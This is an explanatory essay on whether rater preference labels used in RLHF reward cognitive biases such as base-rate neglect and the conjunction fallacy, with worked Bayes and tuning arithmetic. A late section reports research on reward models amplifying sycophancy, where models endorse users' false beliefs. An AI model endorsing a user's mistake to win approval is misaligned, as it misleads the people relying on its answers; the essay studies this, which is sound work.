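# Whether human preference labels reward classic cognitive biases in language-model reasoning

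## Preference labels and the classic biases

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, picking one and repeating. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have tuned, in part on people's judgements of which of two answers to a question is better. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people misjudge probabilities and risks in consistent ways, and that the wrong answer often feels more natural than the right one. If such mistakes persuade the people who compare answers, tuning on their judgements may teach a model to make the same mistakes.

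Assessing that claim takes some knowledge of how the judgements enter a model, and some precision about what the mistakes are.

### From raw text to a tuned model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across a huge collection of web pages, books and code, and training adjusts its internal numbers to improve those predictions. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and human error, but it does not reliably answer questions, because a question on a web page is often followed by another question. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the base model to imitate example answers to instructions, and it learns to answer.

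A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt a rater, meaning a person hired or invited to compare answers, judged better. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book-length introduction to the subject, these labels are used because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The answers should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because different models produce different patterns of text and labels work best when they cover the patterns that the model in training produces.

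Preference labels leave out much of what raters think. Many interfaces ask for degrees of preference, for example on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or an eight-point scale that rules ties out. Developers then commonly reduce the result to a win or loss before training on it, so a slight preference and a certain one get the same label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that raters also differ in how they weigh accuracy, concision, empathy and tone, and a two-way choice doesn't show which of these decided it. When a fluent wrong answer wins, the label alone doesn't show whether the rater believed it or merely liked the prose. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

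From the labels the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The link between scores and labels is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = logistic(β × (r₁ − r₂)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers, and β is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably a rater picks the answer with the higher reward. When β = 1, a rater picks each of two answers with equal rewards half the time, an answer with a 1-point lead 73% of the time, and one with a 3-point lead 95% of the time. When β = 0, the rater chooses at random regardless of the rewards, and when β is very high, the rater almost always picks the answer with the higher reward. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The reward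 model can then score answers that no rater has seen.

Developers usually keep β at one fixed value for all raters and all comparisons. The particular value doesn't matter, because the formula uses only the product of β and the reward difference, so doubling β and halving every reward changes nothing. But Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from the true reward as uniform random noise, and they propose varying β from label to label. The standard formula fits raters who make random mistakes well, but it does not fit raters whose mistakes all lean the same way, and the fitting procedure cannot detect this.

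The last stage, preference tuning, trains the model towards the answers that preference labels favour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The KL weight λ controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point, so with a large λ even lopsided labels move the model only a little. Direct methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization) skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the labelled pairs, using the same Bradley-Terry formula.

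### Who gives the labels

Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference labels for the most popular models, usually through data vendors who recruit and manage the raters. A small contract costs around $500,000 and may run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries and much of the early data going to waste. Ordinary users also contribute labels. ChatGPT has at times shown a user two answers and asked which is better, and the public website Arena is built around such comparisons. Whether a company trains on these votes or only uses them to measure its models varies.

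To cut costs, many teams have turned to AI judges, which are models that compare answers in a person's place. *JudgeProfile* (2026) studies how AI judges differ on subjective matters. Among public datasets, it classes the Arena votes, Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and OpenAI's older WebGPT comparisons as human data, and UltraFeedback and Nectar as AI data. Some labels need neither kind of judge, such as when a developer marks a mathematics answer that matches the known solution as better than one that does not.

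*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), which examined long answers with references, found that AI judges had substantially different preferences from people. Citations swayed both in similar ways in some of the data, but in other data the AI judges relied on superficial features such as answer length or the year of a cited work. A bias that experimenters find in human raters may therefore be weaker, stronger or absent in AI judges, so each case needs its own test.

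Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The largest recent human datasets released for models are Nvidia's HelpSteer series. A researcher who wanted to know how the raters behind a leading assistant treated questions about probability would need labels that the company has not published, and so has to use open datasets or run a new experiment. Lambert warns that preference data can be biased toward length, certain formatting, and agreement with the user's views, and also warns of the influence of an answer's opening words. Lambert does not list errors of probability, which may mean that they are rare or that few people have looked for them.

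### The classic biases

A bias is a tendency to depart in one direction from a normative standard, which is a rule of probability, logic or consistent choice. People who guess too high as often as too low are inaccurate but not biased. Psychologists disagree about whether some of the best-known biases are errors. The definitions below follow the researchers who first described them.

Base-rate neglect is judging a case by its specific evidence while ignoring how common the outcome is. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave volunteers short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. One group believed the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other believed the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the formula for combining evidence with prior probability, the odds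 in the second group should have been 5.44 times those in the first. The average estimates were 55% in the second group and 50% in the first, so the odds differed by a factor of only about 1.2. The volunteers used the base rate correctly when they had no sketch, answering 70% and 30%. But when they read a sketch written to contain no hint of the man's profession, both groups answered 50%.

The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The standard example comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), which describes Linda, a fictional 31-year-old, as outspoken, a philosophy graduate and, in her student days, deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement.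 The second option was chosen by 85% of them, but it cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

A framing effect occurs when rewording a problem changes people's choices even though its content stays the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. Of 152 students, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. A second group of 155 read the same options in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the programme under which 400 people would certainly die. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found the effect with more realistic material. Surgery was more attractive to participants, relative to radiation therapy, when the outcomes were given as chances of living rather than chances of dying.

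Overconfidence is expressing more certainty than one's accuracy justifies. In a 1977 experiment described in the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein looked only at the answers people said they were completely sure of. Between 70% and 85% of those answers were correct.

Some of these biases take more evidence to detect than others. A single reply can show the conjunction fallacy. A framing effect takes two replies, because choosing the sure programme is reasonable under either wording, and only changing the choice when the wording changes is inconsistent. Overconfidence takes many replies, because someone who is 90% sure and wrong may just have been unlucky.

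### A positive test and two answers

Base-rate neglect can be shown with a medical problem that has an exact answer. A disease affects 1% of people. A test detects it in 90% of those who have it and wrongly flags 9% of those who do not. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, work through these same figures for breast cancer screening. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a true positive by the probability of any positive:

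(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

Counting people gives the same result with less effort. Among 1,000 people the numbers come out, after rounding, as follows.

| | Has the disease | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests positive | 9 | 89 | 98 |
| Tests negative | 1 | 901 | 902 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 people who test positive, 9 have the disease, or about 9%. The test is still informative, because a positive result is ten times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one. It therefore raises the odds of disease tenfold, from 1:99 to 10:99, but they remain fairly low because the disease is rare.

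Suppose a language model has written two replies. Answer A gives the chance of disease as about 9%, because 9 of the 10 sick people test positive but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy ones, so most positive results come from healthy people. Answer B gives the chance as 90%. Its prose is smooth and sympathetic, and it says that the test is 90% accurate, so a positive result is strong evidence and the patient should see a specialist soon. Answer B confuses the probability of a positive result given the disease with the probability of the disease given a positive result, and leaves out the 1% base rate.

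Many experts would have given answer B. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, asked 160 gynaecologists this question with the same numbers at the start of a training session, and 60% of them put the chance between 80% and 90%. Another 19% made the opposite mistake of ignoring the test and said 1%. How the numbers are presented makes a large difference. Feufel and colleagues tested 577 medical students, and only about a third solved a problem stated in conditional probabilities, while 68% solved one stated in counts. One problem concerned mushrooms and the other a choir, so some of the gap may come from the content. Answer A is therefore probably easier to accept if it counts people than if it just applies the formula.

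If 70 of 100 raters choose B in this pair and β is 1, the reward difference that best fits their labels is about 0.85 in B's favour, because logistic(0.85) is 0.70. For any positive β, the formula gives the higher reward to the answer that raters choose more often. One such pair would have little effect among the many thousands in a real dataset, and the reward model would learn something general from it only if raters showed the same preference in similar pairs.

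The figure of 70 is invented, though, and Gigerenzer's 60% can't replace it, because the gynaecologists he studied had to produce an answer unaided. A rater sees answer A on the screen, with the counting already done. If judging an answer is easier than writing one, some people who would have said 90% themselves will recognise the better answer when they see it, but it would take an experiment to find out how many.

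### Putting a number on calibration

The 90% in answer B is a claim about the patient, whereas overconfidence concerns how sure a speaker is that an answer is right. A model may express this confidence as a figure or through a hedge such as "I am not sure, but". Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated speaker is 80% confident on each of 200 questions, about 160 of the answers will be correct. On questions of moderate difficulty, people tend to be right less often than their confidence implies. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a research report on such judgements, states that people are typically right on only 75% of the answers to which they assign a probability of 90%.

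Expected calibration error condenses the comparison into one number. It groups answers by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages those gaps, weighted by group size.

A hypothetical model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 (75%) right, a gap of 0.15. It states 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 24 (60%) right, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

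Because the calculation ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one, and a rise in the error after tuning does not by itself show that the model has become overconfident. A model can also have a low error when its confidence is uninformative. If the model in the example, which was right 69 times out of 100, had stated 69% confidence on every question, its error would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

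### Biased answers, biased judging and biased models

Answer B is biased. We can show this from the question, the text and Bayes' rule, without knowing who wrote the answer or what anyone thought of it.

Counting the labels that favour biased answers is a rather indirect way to measure bias in raters. A rater who neglects the base rate may take 90% to be correct and prefer B for that reason. But a rater who knows the right figure may still choose B because its tone is kinder or because it tells the patient what to do next, and a rater who believes the 90% may choose A because it looks more thorough. A rater's judgment can also be biased when neither answer is, for instance if their preference between the same two sound replies flips when somebody rewords the question.

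Bias in a model is a tendency, so measuring it takes many prompts. The usual method comes from psychology. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, in *Instructed to Bias* (2024), write two sets of prompts, one with the feature that sways people and one without it, and compare the model's choices. In one test, the neutral prompt offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. The bias-inducing prompt multiplies both chances by four, giving an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. The first option has the higher expected value both times, but people tend to switch to the second, the target option, once it is certain. The bias score is the share of target choices under the bias-inducing prompts minus the share under the matched neutral ones. A model that picks the target in 90% of bias-inducing prompts and 70% of neutral ones scores 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means the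 strongest possible bias in the human direction.

A score like this measures only the finished model, so it can't identify the stage of training that produced a habit. Pretraining text contains many examples of people reasoning as answer B does, and a base model can pick up the habit before raters compare any answers.

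## Which biased answers are errors

Calling a habit a bias implies that some other answer would have been better. A preference label can therefore reward a bias only if the chosen answer is worse than the rejected one by some standard. The standards behind the classic biases vary considerably in strength, and psychologists have argued over some of them for decades.

### Three kinds of standard

Arithmetic and logic provide the firmest standards, because an answer that breaks one of their rules is wrong whatever the person giving it believes or wants. One such rule is the conjunction rule, which says that two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman note that it holds even in several theories of belief that depart from ordinary probability. Bayes' rule is just as firm when a question supplies every number the formula needs. The rules of syllogisms,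 which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises, are equally firm. If all nurses are hospital staff and some hospital staff smoke, it does not follow that some nurses smoke, since the smokers might all be porters.

Framing effects and decoys violate consistency between choices. A decoy is an option that hardly anyone would pick but that makes a similar, better option look more attractive. Suppose a shopper prefers a cheap camera to a good one, then switches to the good one because the shop has added a third camera that costs more than the good one and takes worse pictures. Either of the first two cameras may be a sensible purchase, but adding a worse third one seems a poor reason to switch between them.

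The standards for calling an answer an error are weakest where reasonable people may weigh things differently. The certainty effect is the extra weight people give to a sure thing, which leads them to switch from the chance of $4,000 to the $3,000 once the smaller sum is certain. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of consistent choice under risk, rules out this switch because both chances have grown by the same factor. But the two versions of this choice offer different prospects, unlike the two versions of a framing problem. Someone who would bitterly regret gambling away a sure $3,000 has a reason to treat them differently, though decision theorists disagree about whether it is a good one. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. This is a mistake if only results matter, but many moral codes hold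 that killing is worse than letting die.

### What "probable" means in the Linda problem

The conjunction fallacy looks like the safest case of error, but even it has attracted serious objections. The best-known critic, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) that for a frequentist, who takes probability to be a long-run frequency, the question about Linda has nothing to do with probability theory because it concerns one woman. Kahneman and Tversky, in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), called this "normative agnosticism" and thought it far too permissive, since it would leave no grounds for correcting someone who gave a 99% chance both to an event and to its not happening. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, a philosophical paper on the dispute, interprets his position as the milder one that there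 are norms for single cases but psychologists have assumed theirs dogmatically.

His objection about language is harder to dismiss. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, pointed out that the Oxford English Dictionary gives "plausible" as one meaning of "probable", and it is quite plausible that Linda is a feminist bank teller. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, tested this by giving the problem to 18 students in Munich and then asking them to explain the word "probability", as the problem used it, to an imaginary foreigner. Fifteen of the students broke the conjunction rule. Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of those 15 students gave no mathematical paraphrase.

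Their explanation is that listeners expect what they hear to be relevant, and Linda's life story would be irrelevant to a question about the sizes of two groups. In a further experiment, they first asked how typical Linda was of each group, so that the story was relevant to that question instead. Violations fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud.

Misreading cannot explain every biased answer, however. Tversky and Kahneman had also devised a betting game that used neither "probable" nor "and". Students picked a sequence of colors and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence contains the shorter, so it can never win when the shorter one loses. But it has a higher share of green, which makes it look more like the die, and 65% of the 125 students who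 played for real money chose it. Gigerenzer replied that these errors, too, largely disappear when people estimate frequencies, but choosing the longer sequence is still a mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman also gave 58 students two arguments about Linda. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The argument from resemblance was more convincing to 65% of the students. The word "probable" does not easily explain this result, because the valid argument stated how the two groups are related. Comparing two arguments is also close to what a rater does.

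The word "and" is also ambiguous. When someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, they mean people in either group, and Ralph Hertwig suspected that participants read "bank tellers and feminists" in the same way. He and Kahneman tested this, with Barbara Mellers as referee, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They asked participants how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Each participant judged only one of the descriptions below, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers are inconsistent across participants if the narrower group gets a higher average. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison online with 1,032 people.

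| Average estimate out of 100 | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, one other question about Linda | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, no other questions | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, five other questions and a ranking | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021, no other questions | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's clearer wording (last column) removed the effect in only one of the four experiments, and the effect reappeared in the much larger replication of that experiment. But Chandrashekar and colleagues found no effect for James, a rebellious college dropout, when they asked about Republicans and about Republicans who were also artists.

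I think some of the original 85% answered a different question and others made a real mistake. With a model's answer, we can often tell which happened. If the answer puts the chance that Linda is a bank teller at 5% and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller at 15%, it is wrong on any reading. If it only calls the feminist bank teller "more probable" given Linda's history, a rater who takes that to mean "more believable" has not endorsed an arithmetic error.

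### Which group supplies the base rate

Using a question's numbers in Bayes' rule gives the right answer for a particular person only if that person comes from the group the numbers describe. Gigerenzer illustrates this with a problem given to 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School. The researchers asked for the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The expected answer was 2%, which 18% of participants gave, while almost half said 95%.

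The 2% figure is based on the assumptions that the test catches every case and that the person was chosen at random from the population. But patients mostly see a doctor because they have symptoms. If 10% of people with this patient's symptoms have the disease, the chance after a positive test is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. If half of them have it, the chance is about 95%.

A rater who prefers a high figure may have a different group in mind. In the medical example, the base rate is 1% and a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by ten. An answer of 90% would be right only if about 47% of the people taking the test had the disease. An answer that stated this assumption would be worth considering, but Answer B is not, because it never mentions the base rate.

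The same doubt applies to the experiment with engineers and lawyers. Kahneman and Tversky told their volunteers that the sketches were drawn at random, but they had written them for the experiment, and Gigerenzer questions whether the word "random" was enough to make people rely on the base rate. When he and his colleagues let participants draw the sketches from an urn themselves, the answers came closer to Bayes' rule than to complete neglect of the base rate. The order of the sketches also mattered. Among people who read the uninformative sketch first, the two groups' answers differed by 37 percentage points in one study, close to the 40-point difference between their base rates, whereas the original experiment had found no difference.

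Kahneman and Tversky replied that even in the urn experiment, the answers to all six informative sketches departed from Bayes' rule in the direction they had predicted. Despite the name "base-rate neglect", they say that people generally give stated base rates too little weight but do not ignore them.

### What natural frequencies change

Natural frequencies are counts of cases within a single group, like those in the earlier table of 1,000 people. Much of Gigerenzer's case rests on how well people reason with them. He reports that when Cosmides and Tooby gave the Harvard problem to Stanford students, 12% solved the original version and 76% solved a version that used counts and supplied the missing facts. When students also marked the sick people and the positive tests on a grid of 100 squares, 23 of 25 succeeded. Across other problems, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that natural frequencies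 roughly tripled the share of answers that followed Bayes' rule, to about half. They attribute the gain to easier arithmetic, since the counts already include the base rate and leave fewer steps.

Kahneman and Tversky accept that counts often help but explain this differently. They argue that counts make it easier to see that one group lies inside another. In one of their studies, 65% of participants gave a higher percentage for men who had had a heart attack and were over 55 than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked for numbers out of 100 men, 25% made this error. Counts do not prevent the error when nothing reveals that one group contains the other. People asked how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "ing" gave a median estimate of 13.4. Others, asked about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth position, gave a median of 4.7, although these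 include all the "ing" words.

Gigerenzer concludes more broadly from such results that mental shortcuts, or heuristics, suit the conditions in which people normally use them, and that people who know less can sometimes guess more accurately. He imagines a doctor in a society without writing, who learns from case after case how often a symptom goes with a disease. Kahneman and Tversky agree that heuristics are often useful, but they doubt that experience reliably corrects the errors they cause. They cite an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and learned the correct diagnosis each time. One disease was three times as common as the other, yet participants later made estimates as if the two were equally common. Gigerenzer answered that, according to Gluck and Bower, participants underused the base rates (how common each disease was) rather than ignoring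 them.

95% is still the wrong answer to a question that specifies random sampling and gives all the numbers. If anything, the success of natural frequencies strengthens the case that it is an error. People who reach the right answer once they can count the cases probably found the percentages hard to combine, and are unlikely to hold a rival view of evidence on which 95% would be right.

Overconfidence raises a similar dispute. In two experiments by Gigerenzer and his colleagues, participants' average confidence in their individual answers was about 15 percentage points higher than the share they got right. When the same people estimated how many of the last 50 questions they had answered correctly, their estimates were nearly exact or slightly too low. Gigerenzer concludes that confidence in a single answer is different from a rate of success, and that a gap between them doesn't violate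 the laws of probability. Kahneman and Tversky reply that experimenters usually tell participants to match their confidence to their success rate, and that people rely on stated confidence. A patient whose surgeon is 99% sure of a full recovery could reasonably complain if such predictions came true only 75% of the time. This reply seems to me decisive for a model that states its confidence to users, because they need that confidence to match how often the model is right, whether or not probability theory requires it for single events.

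### Whether "90% survive" says more than "10% die"

A patient who accepts an operation when told "90% survive" but refuses it when told "10% die" may not be making a mistake, even though the two phrases describe the same outcome. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, suggest that a physician may present a treatment positively or negatively depending on what other treatments are available. A patient who hears "90% survive" could then reasonably infer that the doctor thinks well of the operation, and take that into account.

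The defence works only if the wording reflects somebody's opinion. When an experimenter assigns the wording at random, it gives no information about the treatment, though participants who do not know this may still infer something from it. Incomplete descriptions are also a problem. "200 people will be saved" omits what happens to the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean at least 200. A fairer test always states both how many people are saved and how many die, and changes only the order.

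Dentella and colleagues write that most people choosing between a treatment with 10% mortality and another with 90% survival will lean towards the second. That preference alone does no harm, because the treatments are equally good. It would become an error if the patient paid extra for the treatment with 90% survival, or chose it over one with 9% mortality.

### The case against removing biases from models

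Dentella and colleagues question whether developers should try to remove cognitive biases from language models. They argue that doing so assumes biases do nothing for human thought, when in fact biases let people reach satisfactory solutions in countless situations, and that decisions should depend on a person's knowledge, beliefs and circumstances as well as logic. This argument is persuasive for the certainty effect and omission bias, and for framing effects where the frame carries information. It doesn't justify errors of arithmetic and logic. A shortcut may usually work well and still give 90% where the answer is 9%, and they acknowledge that biases often lead to errors. A shortcut that saves a person time and effort may be worth an occasional mistake, but a model that can do the calculation in a moment gains much less from it.

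They also argue that a model without biases wouldn't be neutral. Their example is a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns, in which case it will hit one. A car with a bias towards inaction carries straight on, and anyone who corrects the bias has decided that it should turn. They are right about omission bias, because no neutral setting exists. The point partly applies to framing effects too. A consistent model makes the same choice under both wordings, but that choice could be the sure option or the gamble, so whoever makes the model consistent has to pick an attitude to risk or let the user supply one. But correcting an answer that breaks the conjunction rule doesn't favour one person's values over another's.

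Finally, Dentella and colleagues argue that someone must choose which biases a model should keep. Keeping those that work well in practice still requires a value judgement, because someone must decide which outcomes are good, and what works varies with context and culture. This argument matters most for the certainty effect and omission bias. For arithmetic errors, a developer still has to decide which ones are worth correcting, but not what the correct answer is. The argument also applies when a developer leaves the labels alone, a case the comment does not discuss, because the majority of a hired workforce then makes the choice.

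### Mistaken and contested preferences

Tversky and Kahneman proposed a test for telling a fallacy from a misunderstanding. For a judgement to count as a fallacy, most people who make it should be willing to accept, after a suitable explanation, that they made a real error, that it was not just a matter of words, and that they should have known better. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted 24 physicians with conjunction errors the physicians had made about patients' symptoms, the physicians did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. The test is useful in doubtful cases, but it cannot be the whole rule, because a logical error is still an error when people don't admit it. Most of the students who saw the valid argument about Linda still found the invalid one more convincing.

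A workable rule is to call a preference mistaken when the reasoning in the chosen answer fails on every fair interpretation of the question and no belief or value the rater could reasonably hold would justify it. A preference for an invalid syllogism is therefore mistaken. So is a preference for the reasoning in the 90% answer to the medical question, unless the answer gives grounds for thinking the patient comes from a high-risk group. If the prompt leaves unclear which group the patient comes from or what "probable" means, the preference is only contested. Preferences for certainty or inaction are also contested, provided the chosen answer's facts and arithmetic are correct.

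Framing effects need different treatment because the mistake lies in a pair of preferences. If a rater favours the sure option under one wording and the gamble under another that adds no new information, at least one of the two labels does not reflect a settled view, but the labels don't show which one.

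## How a rater's bias could reach a model

A rater's mistaken preference for the 90% answer can change how a model reasons only after developers fit a reward model to raters' preferences and then use it to tune the language model. Either step can remove, preserve or amplify the mistake.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that preference labels teach a model to reason badly needs all of the following to be true.

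1. Raters prefer the biased answer when they see it next to a sound one. This is false if raters who compare two answers that differ only in their reasoning usually choose the sound one.
2. The data contain enough of these comparisons, or enough comparisons in which raters reward something that tends to go with biased answers. This is false if removing all such pairs leaves the tuned model unchanged.
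3. The reward model learns the preference. This is false if it scores sound answers at least as highly as biased ones on new pairs where raters chose the biased one.
4. Tuning strengthens the preference. This is false if biased answers become no more frequent as tuning pushes the model harder towards high rewards.
5. The behaviour carries over to new problems. This is false if the tuned model makes the error only on problems that closely resemble those in the labelled pairs.

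A biased reward model does not prove that raters are biased. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers made to differ mainly in one feature, such as jargon or vagueness. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, three people to a pair, and reward models scored the same kind of pairs. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with reward-model choices but at −0.12 with human choices.

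The reward models gave higher scores to features that people did not prefer. Their training labels may partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 labelled pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, and when only one used lists, it won 65.5% of the time. Jargon may have been more common in answers that were better for other reasons. In the same way, a reward model could learn to give higher scores to confident answers about probability, even if no rater had preferred a wrong answer.

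### How tuning enlarges a majority

Suppose 60% of raters choose answer B, the 90% answer, over answer A. With β = 1, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to their labels gives B a reward ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 higher than A's.

Preference tuning then weighs the rewards against a penalty of λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the tuned model's probabilities differ from the original ones. This trade-off has a known ideal solution, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use to study how tuning treats minority views:

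tuned probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / λ)

Dividing the expression for B by the expression for A gives the odds between them:

odds of B after tuning = odds of B before tuning × exp(reward gap / λ)

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and λ = 0.1, tuning raises the odds of B, the wrong answer, to exp(4.05), or a little over 57 to 1. The model then gives the wrong answer about 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters chose it. If only 40% of raters choose B, the gap is −0.405 and the tuned model favours A by the same 57 to 1. A smaller λ would make either shift larger.

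| Raters who choose B | Reward gap | Tuned model gives B, λ = 1 | Tuned model gives B, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.405 | 40% | 2% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 0.040 | 51% | 60% |
| 53% | 0.120 | 53% | 77% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98% |

With λ = 1 and equal starting odds, the model gives each answer exactly as often as raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues point out that without the penalty, even a 51% majority would lead the model to give the majority's answer every time.

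Equal starting odds are a convenient assumption. If the model originally gave B only 1% of the time, the same labels and λ would raise that to 37%. If it gave B once in 10,000 answers, they would raise it to about 0.6%. A model that already reasons well about base rates is therefore hard to bias in this way, because it rarely writes the biased answer that tuning would reinforce.

A real model can also word each conclusion in many ways, and then tuning does not always increase a bias, even if biased answers win most comparisons. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that under gentle tuning, with a large λ, whether the bias grows or shrinks depends on the biased answers' average log-odds of winning. Suppose biased answers win 60% of the time against nine-tenths of the sound answers, but the remaining tenth of the sound answers explain the error so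 clearly that they win 99% of the time. Biased answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.1, so gentle tuning reduces the bias. Under strong tuning, the highest-scoring answers dominate, so a few very good explanations or very persuasive mistakes can determine whether the bias grows or shrinks.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether a reward gap predicts sycophantic behaviour, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement with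 the mistake became more common on questions where endorsing answers had scored higher on average, and rarer where correcting answers had. This is good evidence that reward gaps affect behaviour, though choosing among finished answers is a simpler process than tuning a model.

The odds of 57 to 1 are an idealized endpoint. Real training usually stops before reaching it, and a reward model that has to score every kind of prompt cannot fit each pair exactly. The value of λ is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, which depends on β. With β at 2, a λ of 0.05 would have produced the same odds.

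### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose 80% of raters would choose the sound answer if they paid attention, but random slips reverse 30% of all labels. The sound answer then wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time, and its reward advantage falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The slips weaken the preference for the sound answer, but they would reverse it only if they affected more than half of the labels. Collecting more labels also helps, because chance variation averages out and the estimate of the 62% share becomes more precise.

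When raters make the same mistake, the share of labels favoring the wrong answer rises, and collecting more labels doesn't correct it. If 60% of all raters would take the test's 90% accuracy for the patient's chance of disease, a sample of 10,000 raters only measures that 60% more precisely than a sample of 100. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about raters under stress. If stress raises the preference for some kind of answer by 15 percentage points, and a fifth of the labels come from stressed raters, the overall share shifts by 3 points however large the dataset. As the table shows, moving from 50% to 53% could have a visible effect after strong tuning. The paper presents a hypothesis and no measurements, but the same arithmetic applies to a reasoning error.

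Raters who work for the same vendor under the same instructions may also make similar judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average less certain but does not change the shift. Checking whether raters agree will not reveal a shared bias, because raters who make the same mistake agree.

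Real labels show some sign of shared errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent ratings in two RLHF datasets were skewed in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful. Some narrow majorities would have changed by chance, and judgements of harm differ greatly from judgements of probability. Still, the result counts against treating all inconsistency as noise.

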